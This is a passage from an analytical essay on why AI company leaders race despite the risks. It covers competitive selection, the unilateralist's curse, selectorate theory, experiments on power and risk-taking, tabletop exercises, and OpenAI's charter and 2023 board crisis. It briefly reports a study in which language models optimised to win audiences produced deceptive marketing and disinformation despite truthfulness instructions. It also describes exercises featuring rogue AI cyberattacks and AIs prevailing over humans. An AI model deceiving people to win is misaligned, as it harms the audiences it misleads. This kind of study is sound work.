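2. Investors and cloud providers decide whom to supply, and they prefer the developers they expect to earn the most.
3. A developer that might hold back a finished model because of its dangers looks like a worse investment.
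4. That developer therefore gets less computing power and eventually drops out of the leading group.

Suppose two labs start with equal computing power. One doubles its computing power every year, while the other turns down some deals and grows by 60 percent a year. After three years the slower lab has 34 percent of their combined computing power, and after ten years it has less than 10 percent. Suppose also that the slower lab uses 30 percent of its computing power for safety and its rival uses 10 percent. Even if neither lab changes its policy and nobody changes their mind, the share of their combined computing power used for safety falls from 20 percent to about 17 percent in the first three years.

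The third step is the doubtful one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet by Mowshowitz's count the company has raised $141 billion. Even Karpf, who does not want Amodei to set the pace for the industry, describes Anthropic as winning the race. Investors clearly don't shun a company for talking about danger. But Mowshowitz also thinks that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. If that is right, investors will fund a company that worries about danger as long as acting on those worries costs them little.

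This argument is a special case of one in Scott Alexander's influential blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses Moloch, a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for a system that everyone hates and nobody runs. In a fierce enough competition, somebody finds a way to get ahead by sacrificing something that all the competitors value. The others must make the same sacrifice or lose their place to people who will. Once they have all made it, nobody is ahead and they have all lost something they valued.

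*Notes From Moloch*, a reader's digest of the essay, quotes a warning against blaming this only on the greed of capitalists. Some are greedy, but others would lose their business to a rival if they behaved better. Politicians can face the same pressure. A lawmaker who thinks prison terms are too long may keep quiet, because a single murder by a released prisoner could end the lawmaker's career.

Alexander names four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the competitors' need to give people some of what they want, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken them. A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that he seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that people who were only 95 percent selfish could escape the trap. Whether the other 5 percent helps depends on how fierce the competition is, because a company about to run out of money can't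 act on a slight preference for safety the way a comfortably profitable one can.

*Moloch's Bargain*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar effect in language models optimised to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. The study tested programs, not executives, but it shows that rewarding success alone can produce dishonesty that nobody asked for.

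### The most optimistic actor decides for everyone

Selection can favour recklessness even among people who care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who can each launch a project that would affect everybody. Each estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful and each of N actors has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

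1 − (1 − p)^N.

If six actors each have an independent 20 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 74 percent. The actors may be right on average, but the most optimistic one determines the outcome.

One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat had no commercial motive, and other physicists who noticed the same thing may well have kept quiet.

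As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each actor treat being the only one in favour as evidence of a mistake. In one version of their model, when there is only one actor, that actor should go ahead if the estimated value is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1, the size of the typical error, with four.

The 74 percent figure depends on the errors being independent. The heads of AI companies read the same research and hire from the same small pool, so their errors probably overlap. If all six shared a single error, the chance would be 20 percent, but they would all make the mistake together and none would object. The model also assumes that the project's value does not depend on who carries it out, while the head of an AI company usually believes that it does.

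*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without wider consent. The model partly supports this view, because when many actors decide independently, at least one of them will very likely carry out a good project. But the same arithmetic makes agreements to stop harder to reach. If a good treaty needs all six parties and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 74 percent of the time. Voting does much better. If four of the six had to approve, the same independent errors would let a harmful project through less than 2 percent of the time and block a good treaty about 10 percent of the time.

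A similar filter affects who founds AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page of their online supplement, that some people already worried in 2015 that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, and that none of them founded OpenAI. But they also quote Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So some people who saw a danger still passed the filter, which seems to have favoured those who thought they could handle it.

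### Leaders depend on the people who can remove them

Selectorate theory explains a leader's policies in terms of who keeps that leader in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The political scientists who developed the theory apply it to all organisations. The speaker in a Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, lists shareholders, citizens and the Saudi royal family as groups with a say in who leads.

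Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, apply the theory to companies. (This is Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, not the co-author of the race model described earlier.) A leader can win support with private rewards, which only the coalition receives, or with public goods, which everybody in the organisation enjoys. Suppose a leader can either divide 100 among the coalition or spend it all on a public good worth 5 to each person. A coalition of 10 would prefer to split the money and get 10 each. In a coalition of 1,000, each member's share would be only 0.1, so the leader keeps more support by providing the public good. The two options are worth the same to members when the coalition has 20 people.

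Leaders are safest when they need few supporters and can draw them from a large pool, called the selectorate. Supporters who help a challenger take power cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If a leader needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 20, a defector has an even chance of being among the challenger's 10. In a selectorate of 1,000, the chance is 1 in 100, so supporters have more reason to stay loyal.

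The people with the legal power to remove an AI company's leader may not be the ones whose support the leader most needs. OpenAI's board had that power in 2023, but the staff and investors turned out to be part of the winning coalition. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust that appoints most of the directors. Staff who own shares therefore have influence in both companies. They gain when the share price rises, though many also care about safety.

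The public has no say in choosing either company's leader. For Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, a company's public goods are dividends and a rising share price, which benefit every shareholder. Giving shareholders more power over an AI company would therefore push its leader to serve them, and might do nothing for people who bear the risk without owning shares. Voters do bear that risk, and Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) argue in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that leaders who need a larger coalition put more emphasis on effective public policy. But voters must be able to tell which policies are effective, and that is hard when the danger is technical and still in the future.

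Accountability also gives leaders more reason to hide bad news, because those who need many supporters are easier to remove. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 372 randomly chosen US companies and 91 accused of accounting fraud between 1989 and 2001. Managers who depended on a large coalition were more likely to misreport their results. Before the fraud, senior managers earned less than the theory predicted from their company's structure and reported performance, which is evidence against simple greed as the motive. Fraud allegations followed in more than 80 percent of cases in the highest-risk group, compared with under 2.5 percent in the lowest. The head of an AI company could have the same reason to play down an alarming safety test, although the study covered only financial reports.

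The theory's most questionable premise is that leaders want above all to keep their jobs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite one estimate that only 6.1 percent of chief executives lose their posts even in the tenth of companies with the worst share returns. Executives that secure can pursue other aims. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith answer that dismissals may be rare partly because successful cover-ups prevent them. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If he did stop, at the risk of losing his job, he would be a clear exception to the theory.

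### How the job changes what a leader believes

Motivated reasoning means demanding less evidence for a conclusion one wants to reach. The head of an AI company has a motive to believe the company's plan is safe, because their fortune, reputation and life's work all look better if it is. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would be safe, so an optimistic leader seldom meets evidence that would force them to reconsider. People who disagree tend to leave, and the leader then hears fewer objections. A leader who still worries can decide that if somebody is going to build the technology, it had better be their own company.

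Hiring and firing can produce the same result without any self-deception. The blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* imagines a profitable option that carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, where people's estimates of that risk vary at random. A company that hires only people who think the risk is acceptably low ends up with staff who sincerely believe the option is right. Suppose estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent and the company hires only people whose estimates are below 8. The average estimate inside the company is then 4 percent, less than half the true risk, and a leader who polled the staff would get that figure even if everyone answered honestly.

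Departures do not always follow this pattern. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk at more than 10 percent over the next decade. Hubinger evidently held this view while in a senior job, so Anthropic has not driven out everyone who is alarmed. It is harder to tell whether people like Hubinger can change what the company does.

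Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that game theory is needed to explain why people build something that might kill them. They accept that there is a little truth in this explanation, since a researcher may well reason that OpenAI will go ahead regardless, so they might as well take the salary. But they think it is overused, because people have often harmed themselves with their own inventions without a race forcing them to take the risk. The rocket pioneer Max Valier gave hundreds of talks about travelling to the Moon and Mars before one of his experimental engines exploded in 1930 and killed him. Yudkowsky and Soares blame ordinary optimism about a first attempt, attachment to a beautiful idea, and growing used to danger.

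Medicine offers an example of people growing used to danger. By the 1950s anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists had studied the problem, but the rate was good by the standards of health care, and they seem to have come to see each death as bad luck. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and deaths fell by a factor of 100. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same habit in AI. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least 10,000 times as high.

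Motivated reasoning doesn't easily explain Amodei's figure, since a man deceiving himself would presumably have settled on a lower one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many people in the industry repeat such numbers without really believing them. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because its defenders can then dismiss a low estimate as self-deception and a high one as empty talk.

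They have firmer evidence about the belief that it had better be us who build advanced AI. They report that engineers now justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, but that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, so the reason came after the decision it is supposed to explain. But Chinese companies have since become serious competitors, and some of the engineers may be responding to new facts.

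If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the main cause, ending the race would not be enough, because a single developer with no rivals could still grow used to the danger. Somebody outside the company would need to check its judgement.

### When competition rewards care

In describing a race to the top, Amodei starts from the same forces of selection but reaches the opposite conclusion. Skilled researchers are scarce, and many would rather work for a responsible company. If a careful developer hires them, its rivals lose people they need and have a selfish reason to copy whatever attracted them. Amodei uses this pressure by having recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on companies.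 The public can also use Anthropic's published risk analyses to press for better oversight.

This does not require the rivals to have good motives or the developer that starts it to be in the lead. Amodei's strategy is to show that a responsible practice is affordable and then let the market spread it. He rejects the common reading that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. There is some evidence that responsible practices do spread. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

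The argument is weakest where safety requires large sacrifices. Rivals will copy a practice if losing recruits would hurt them more than adopting it, which is more likely for publishing a safety report than for giving up six months of progress. Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company was willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted pacing to apply to everyone. Anthropic later went further by delaying training for six weeks, and whether any rival does the same will be a good test of the theory.

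A leading company can do more to pull others toward better practices, but it also speeds up the whole field, which Amodei calls a real tension. It attracts money to the industry and shows rivals what is possible, and both effects shorten the time available for safety work. In Gan's model, better practices would not make up for the lost time, because extra safety research without a limit on speed leaves most of the danger in place. Amodei maintains that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. But a company that believes this has a reason to stay in front whatever happens, and Karpf thinks that even a sincere leader in that position should not set the pace.

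### What slack does to selection

All these forces weaken when competitors have slack, or room to do something other than compete. Alexander's later essay *Studies On Slack* imagines animals whose eyes work only after three mutations. Under intense competition, animals with only the first mutation die out, because they need slightly more food without seeing any better. Where competition is relaxed, a few of them survive long enough for their descendants to develop a working eye. Safety research that takes five years to produce results needs the same kind of protection from competition.

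A large technical lead provides slack because a developer can stop for tests without losing its place. Founder control also provides slack, because investors cannot easily dismiss a founder who accepts lower profits. A third source is the scarcity of top AI researchers, which, according to Brookings' *Researchers united*, gives them unusual influence over their employers. The paper adds that they have less ego at stake than their leaders and less reason to maximise the share price at all costs. But they may not always use their influence for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used theirs to bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

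The more freedom leaders have, the more their character matters. A founder whom nobody can remove can spend money on safety or ignore it. Careful leaders don't offset careless ones, because a careless leader can speed up the whole industry and a careful one can't stop it. Giving every company head more freedom could therefore increase the danger even if most of them used it well.

A company cannot create slack for its whole industry by competing less hard, because it would fall behind. *Studies On Slack* describes a solution in which an outer body sets rules for the competitors inside it and punishes those who break them. Companies do this to stop employees from neglecting their work, and states do it to stop theft. But the rules must target the right behavior. In one experiment, scientists divided insects into groups and killed off any group that grew too large, hoping the insects would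 evolve to have fewer young. The insects evolved to eat one another's young instead. Similarly, a limit on releasing powerful models might lead developers to keep building them and use them in secret.

### How to tell selection from shaping

If people at AI companies are less worried than outsiders, it may be because the companies attract and keep less worried people, or because the work makes people less worried. A survey taken at one time can't separate these effects. Researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions before they joined and every year afterwards, even if they left.

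Suppose the average estimate of the risk of catastrophe among a company's 100 staff falls from 20 percent to 12 percent over three years. If nobody left and each person's estimate dropped by 8 points, the whole fall is due to people changing their minds. But the average could also fall this far without anyone changing their mind. For example, 40 people with an average estimate of 26 percent might have left, and the company might have replaced them with 40 who averaged 6 percent, while the other 60 stayed at an average of 16 percent.

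People may also change their minds because they have learned something, so the survey would need a comparison group, such as researchers who turned down an offer from the company. If both groups grow less worried at the same rate, new evidence about AI is the likelier cause, but if only those who took the job grow less worried, the job is probably the cause.

The survey should also ask people what they think would happen if they refused to take part. Elon Musk once warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and later founded an AI company. In remarks from June 2025 quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he said he had dragged his feet for years and then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". The change he described was mainly in how much difference he thought staying out would make, and a survey that covered only the size of the danger could miss it.

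## Experiments and simulation games on competition and power

Experimenters can randomly assign who gets power and what risks they face, whereas surveys can only follow people who chose to work in AI. If people randomly given power then behave worse, it can't be because worse people sought it. However, most participants in these experiments are students or online volunteers. Simulation games often include experts and officials, but their conditions aren't randomly assigned, and no two sessions are alike.

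### A race between online volunteers

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the model in which developers imitate whoever is doing well, turned an AI race into a two-player game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired online volunteers as rival companies developing a technology. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end.

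The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe development also earned more in each round. It earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development earned 1 and 0.6. But every unsafe choice added to the risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied lost everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

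Under these rules, a single unsafe choice raises a player's expected score in every version of the game, unless the rival responds with unsafe choices too. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe throughout can expect 59 points, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins outright with 110.4 points. Even in the 90 percent version, one unsafe round in nine carries a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the expected score is about 99.

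Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, so they could not change them afterwards. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. How safely people played differed by less than 3 percent of a standard deviation between the 60 and 90 percent versions, and people who chose cautious gambles played unsafe about as often as those who chose risky ones.

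The researchers added the 10 percent version after the first results surprised them. People played unsafe more often in it than in the other two versions, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and regressions both support the direction reported here.) So the players took some account of risk, but once it was substantial, raising it further made no visible difference.

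With their original predictions set aside, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Two players in the same race share a history and may behave alike for many reasons, so the larger figure probably overstates how much one player's move affected the other's.

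The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. In a simpler regression, leaders were slightly more likely to play unsafe overall, perhaps because playing unsafe is how people get ahead.

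The rules of the game may also have caused some of this effect. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player far behind had little to lose by speeding up. By contrast, a real AI developer in third place could still cause a disaster with a careless release.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four types of player: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in whether they start safe or unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always playing unsafe does best. At 60 percent it is best to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90 percent to start safe and then copy. This resembles what people did, but the model fits the data best when success hardly affects whose strategy others adopt, which means much of what people did was noise. At the best-fitting setting, a player would switch to a strategy that earned 50 points more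 only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by pure chance.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, as in a stag hunt. It also suggests a limit to what openness can achieve. Unsafe play was common even though players could see their rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, which is more than any AI company knows about another. In the registered type of model, a typical player had a just over 60 percent chance of playing unsafe even when the two players were level and both had just played safe. Players could not make agreements, and could punish a rival only by taking shortcuts themselves. Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they could respond when a rival sped up, but over about nine rounds with a stranger they rarely settled into restraint.

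The experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless. Every player in every version had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one. Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't assign rivals' moves at random, and they say that the links between one round and the next do not prove causation.

Players in the game who cut corners also risked only their own earnings, while an AI company can put the public in danger. People might be more careful if their shortcuts could hurt others, or less careful if others bore most of the harm. The volunteers, 44 percent of them from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland, decided alone and within two minutes. A company's decision to release a model involves engineers, lawyers and a board, any of whom may object.

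### Giving people real power at random

Power itself may also change how people treat those who depend on them. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested this by giving some students control over others' pay. In the first study, 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland were randomly appointed as leaders. The rest were followers, who sat in the same room but had no say in the pay decisions.

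Each leader made one anonymous decision. In the basic version, a leader who changed nothing received 220 points, and the single follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to add 20 to the follower's pay, or could gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had more power in the form of three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and cost the followers 180 in total. Others had both. The estimated chance that a leader would choose to gain at the group's expense rose with each kind of power:

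| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second study, with 240 students, tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. A randomly chosen 72 of them received two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish fourth option in the third.

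Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47 percent of those whose power stayed low never used it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 percent in the group that gained power, and stayed between 13 and 15 percent in the other group. Most of the increase came in the third stage, and the second-stage rise was too small to be conclusive on its own. In the simplest model of how selfishness grew over the game, gaining power had a standardised effect of 0.54, which is fairly large for a study of this kind.

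Because chance decided who gained power, these results rule out selection. They don't fully separate shaping from pressure, however, because leaders could have responded to the changes in their situation without changing as people. The fourth option tripled what leaders could gain by acting selfishly, so those who took it may just have faced a bigger temptation. Extra followers did not raise the gain, but they spread the harm. A leader with one follower took 60 points from that person, while a leader with three took 20 from each, which may have felt less cruel.

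This confusion matters less for AI than for psychology, because power in the AI industry brings the same two changes. The head of a frontier developer stands to gain far more from a selfish decision than a junior manager does, and the harm may be spread over millions of strangers. The remedy still depends on the cause, because better incentives would relieve the pressure on leaders but might not undo any way power has shaped them. An experimenter could tell the two apart by taking the extra power away again and checking whether leaders returned to their earlier conduct.

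Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty acted less selfishly at the start, but gaining power affected them as much as it affected other leaders. The effect of power on the growth of selfishness was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone but did not administer it, so a related trait may be responsible for the difference.

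*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), a later experiment by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, used the same two kinds of power and included questions about how leaders reasoned about moral problems. Having more followers weakened leaders' principled moral reasoning, while having more options enabled them to serve themselves. Two research teams have now linked discretion to selfish conduct in experiments with real money. This supports limits on what a leader may do alone, whatever the psychological explanation.

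### Power that people only remember

In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues came to the more hopeful conclusion that power strengthens whatever moral character a person already has. They measured this character by asking people how much being caring, fair, generous and so on mattered to their sense of who they were. Psychologists call this moral identity.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment with 102 students. Some wrote an essay about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about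 power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

A survey of 173 working adults produced a similar pattern. Among people with a weak moral identity, assertive ones were more likely than passive ones to report having cheated their employer in the past week. The reverse was true among people with a strong moral identity. But people who care about seeming moral may also be less willing to report cheating, and the survey did not assign power at random.

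If DeCelles and colleagues are right, choosing the right person to run an AI company would be one of the best safeguards, because power would make a good leader better. The honesty result from Bendahan and colleagues suggests otherwise. The two teams measured different traits, so both could be correct. But Bendahan's leaders controlled other people's money, while the students in the essay experiment only remembered having power. The essay experiment also split 102 students between two essays, so the 2-point gap between the moral identity groups depends on perhaps 50 people.

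Much of the psychology of power uses this essay method, and its findings have a poor replication record. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an influential study, reported that feeling powerful makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. FORRT, an open-science group that catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study in its entry on it. That attempt, part of the 2016 project Many Labs 3, failed. Bendahan and colleagues had cited the original finding as one reason why power might corrupt, so their explanation is now less secure, although their own results don't depend on it.

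Adam Galinsky, who worked on the original study, defended the essay method with Lammers, Dubois and others in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. The paper reports four experiments in which the effects shrank or even reversed when people found it hard to remember an episode of power. This is plausible, since a student who struggles to think of one may feel powerless. It could explain some failed replications, but it also means the essay doesn't reliably make people feel powerful. Another study, *Social and Personal Power*, found no effect on people's readiness to act compared with a control group, and suggests that a change in the instructions may be the reason.

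Bendahan and colleagues also warn that participants who write about power may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. An effect that depends on how easily people remember something, or on the wording of the instructions, is a poor guide to how someone who runs a large company every day behaves. This applies equally to the hopeful result about moral identity and the gloomy ones.

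*Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. A start-up struggling to attract investors may therefore exaggerate for reasons that have little to do with arrogance.

### Rehearsing an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about AI races, usually four teams play as governments, such as those of China and the United States, and AI companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. The organisers can cut it to about three, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version didn't work.

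*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes the game after its creators had run 30 events. They hoped it would identify critical decisions and reveal gaps in research, but also educate players and promote shared visions of beneficial AI. The last two aims are reasonable for a teaching exercise, but they make it harder to treat the outcomes as neutral evidence. Players who have spent an afternoon learning about the dangers of racing may cooperate at the end because of that lesson.

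TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, and two nuclear powers in the simulation were soon close to war.

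These experienced players chose the export ban themselves, and notably quickly. But the moderator decided how much the ban raised the chance of an invasion. If a game's designers think export bans lead to war, bans in the game will tend to lead to war. The session is therefore better evidence of what such players try than of what would happen as a result, and one session can't establish how often players race.

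The choice of roles can affect the result just as much. A player in another AI tabletop exercise described two sessions. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI and more competent than most people expect. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, while the other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AIs won easily, which the player attributed to China having much less leverage than the United States.

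In this game, cooperation came after a powerful government had already decided it wanted to stop. That fits the race models, in which an agreement is easier to reach if one side is known to prefer it. But the organisers had written this preference into the role, so the game can't show how likely a real government is to adopt it. The result does suggest that a cautious government also needs the means to influence everyone else.

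RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, runs exercises in which serving officials take part. These concern crises more than races between developers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, in which players acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president after rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. They favoured completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate. If an AI had caused the attack, they said, it might have spread through so many systems that an effective response would be nearly impossible.

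Another set of ten RAND exercises, with 119 participants including senior officials, did include a race (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several governments and other groups rushed to acquire similar AI-enabled biological weapons. The danger was already obvious to the players, whereas a company deciding whether to train a stronger model has to judge a danger that may not yet have appeared.

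RAND has since used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI emergency. Few studies of any kind have had so many people with real authority work through an AI problem.

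Even so, RAND's exercises test officials' ability to respond more than their willingness to show restraint. In the cyberattack scenario, the crisis had already begun, so nobody had to give up an economic lead to prevent it. The players' doubts about their own capabilities are useful evidence about government readiness, partly because officials have little reason to exaggerate their weakness to colleagues. But the players made these judgements in a few hours, and nobody tested them against a real attack.

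### How far the results apply to real power-holders

The race experiment and the experiments with real power both found that a person's situation affects how they behave, even when they are put in it by chance. Volunteers who avoided risky gambles still took shortcuts against a rival, and students who had endorsed a fair rule broke it once they had more to gain. The simulation games support this less clearly, because their players knew they were acting a part. Somebody playing the United States may act aggressively because they think the United States would.

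The studies disagree more about character. In the race experiment, willingness to take risks made no detectable difference. Honesty affected how Bendahan's leaders behaved at first, but not how much power changed them. In the essay experiment, moral identity reversed the effect of power. That last result relies on the least dependable method, so it is a weak reason to trust an AI company's leader with unlimited discretion. Measuring moral identity in leaders who hold real power over other people's money would provide better evidence.

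The leaders in Bendahan's experiment also faced unusually few constraints. They acted anonymously, followers could not remove them, and the researchers did not punish selfish choices. The closest match in the AI industry is a founder with enough votes to overrule everyone else, although a founder's decisions attract far more attention. A chief executive who answers to an active board resembles these leaders less, as does an elected official. The 78 percent figure is therefore not a forecast of how company heads will behave.

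Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. Leaders in the second study earned $59 on average, which is enough to matter to a student but far less than a stake in a frontier developer is worth. Someone who would give up $20 to be fair might not give up $1 billion. But the head of an AI company also has a reputation to lose and may fear a catastrophe that would kill their own family too, and neither experiment includes comparable risks.

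Random assignment also removes the competition for power, which may matter a great deal. People become heads of AI companies because they wanted the job and beat others to it. If those who compete hardest for power are also the people it changes most, a study of randomly chosen students will underestimate the problem. If boards and investors are good at picking people who can resist temptation, the study will overestimate it. An experimenter could test the effect of competition by having half the leaders win their positions in a contest and choosing the rest by lot.

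## What became of company safety structures and written promises

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected pressure from money and rivalry, so they created unusual ownership structures and made written promises to help them resist it. The companies have since come under much of that pressure, with far more at stake than in any experiment.

### OpenAI's charter and its limits on investors

OpenAI's founders started it in December 2015 partly because they distrusted Google. In May 2015, Altman had written to Elon Musk, who became a co-founder, that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They made OpenAI a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to demand profits.

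In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise makes sense in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leading team can take every precaution if the team behind it doesn't mind losing.

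OpenAI has not stepped aside for anyone, and it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so Euronews (2026) went too far when it took *Our principles*, the new statement of the company's aims that Altman published in April, to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman also wrote in April that the solution to the lure of AGI was "for no one to have the ring", and someone who believes this has little reason to help a single project finish first.

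By 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, needed more money than donors would give. It set up a company that could take investment, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, and assigned anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, under a clause whose wording Willison (2026) has traced over the years.

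### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Brockman, and Brockman resigned the same day. The board had all the formal power. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat and learned of the decision just before the public did.

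Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days.

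Microsoft weakened the board's position by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

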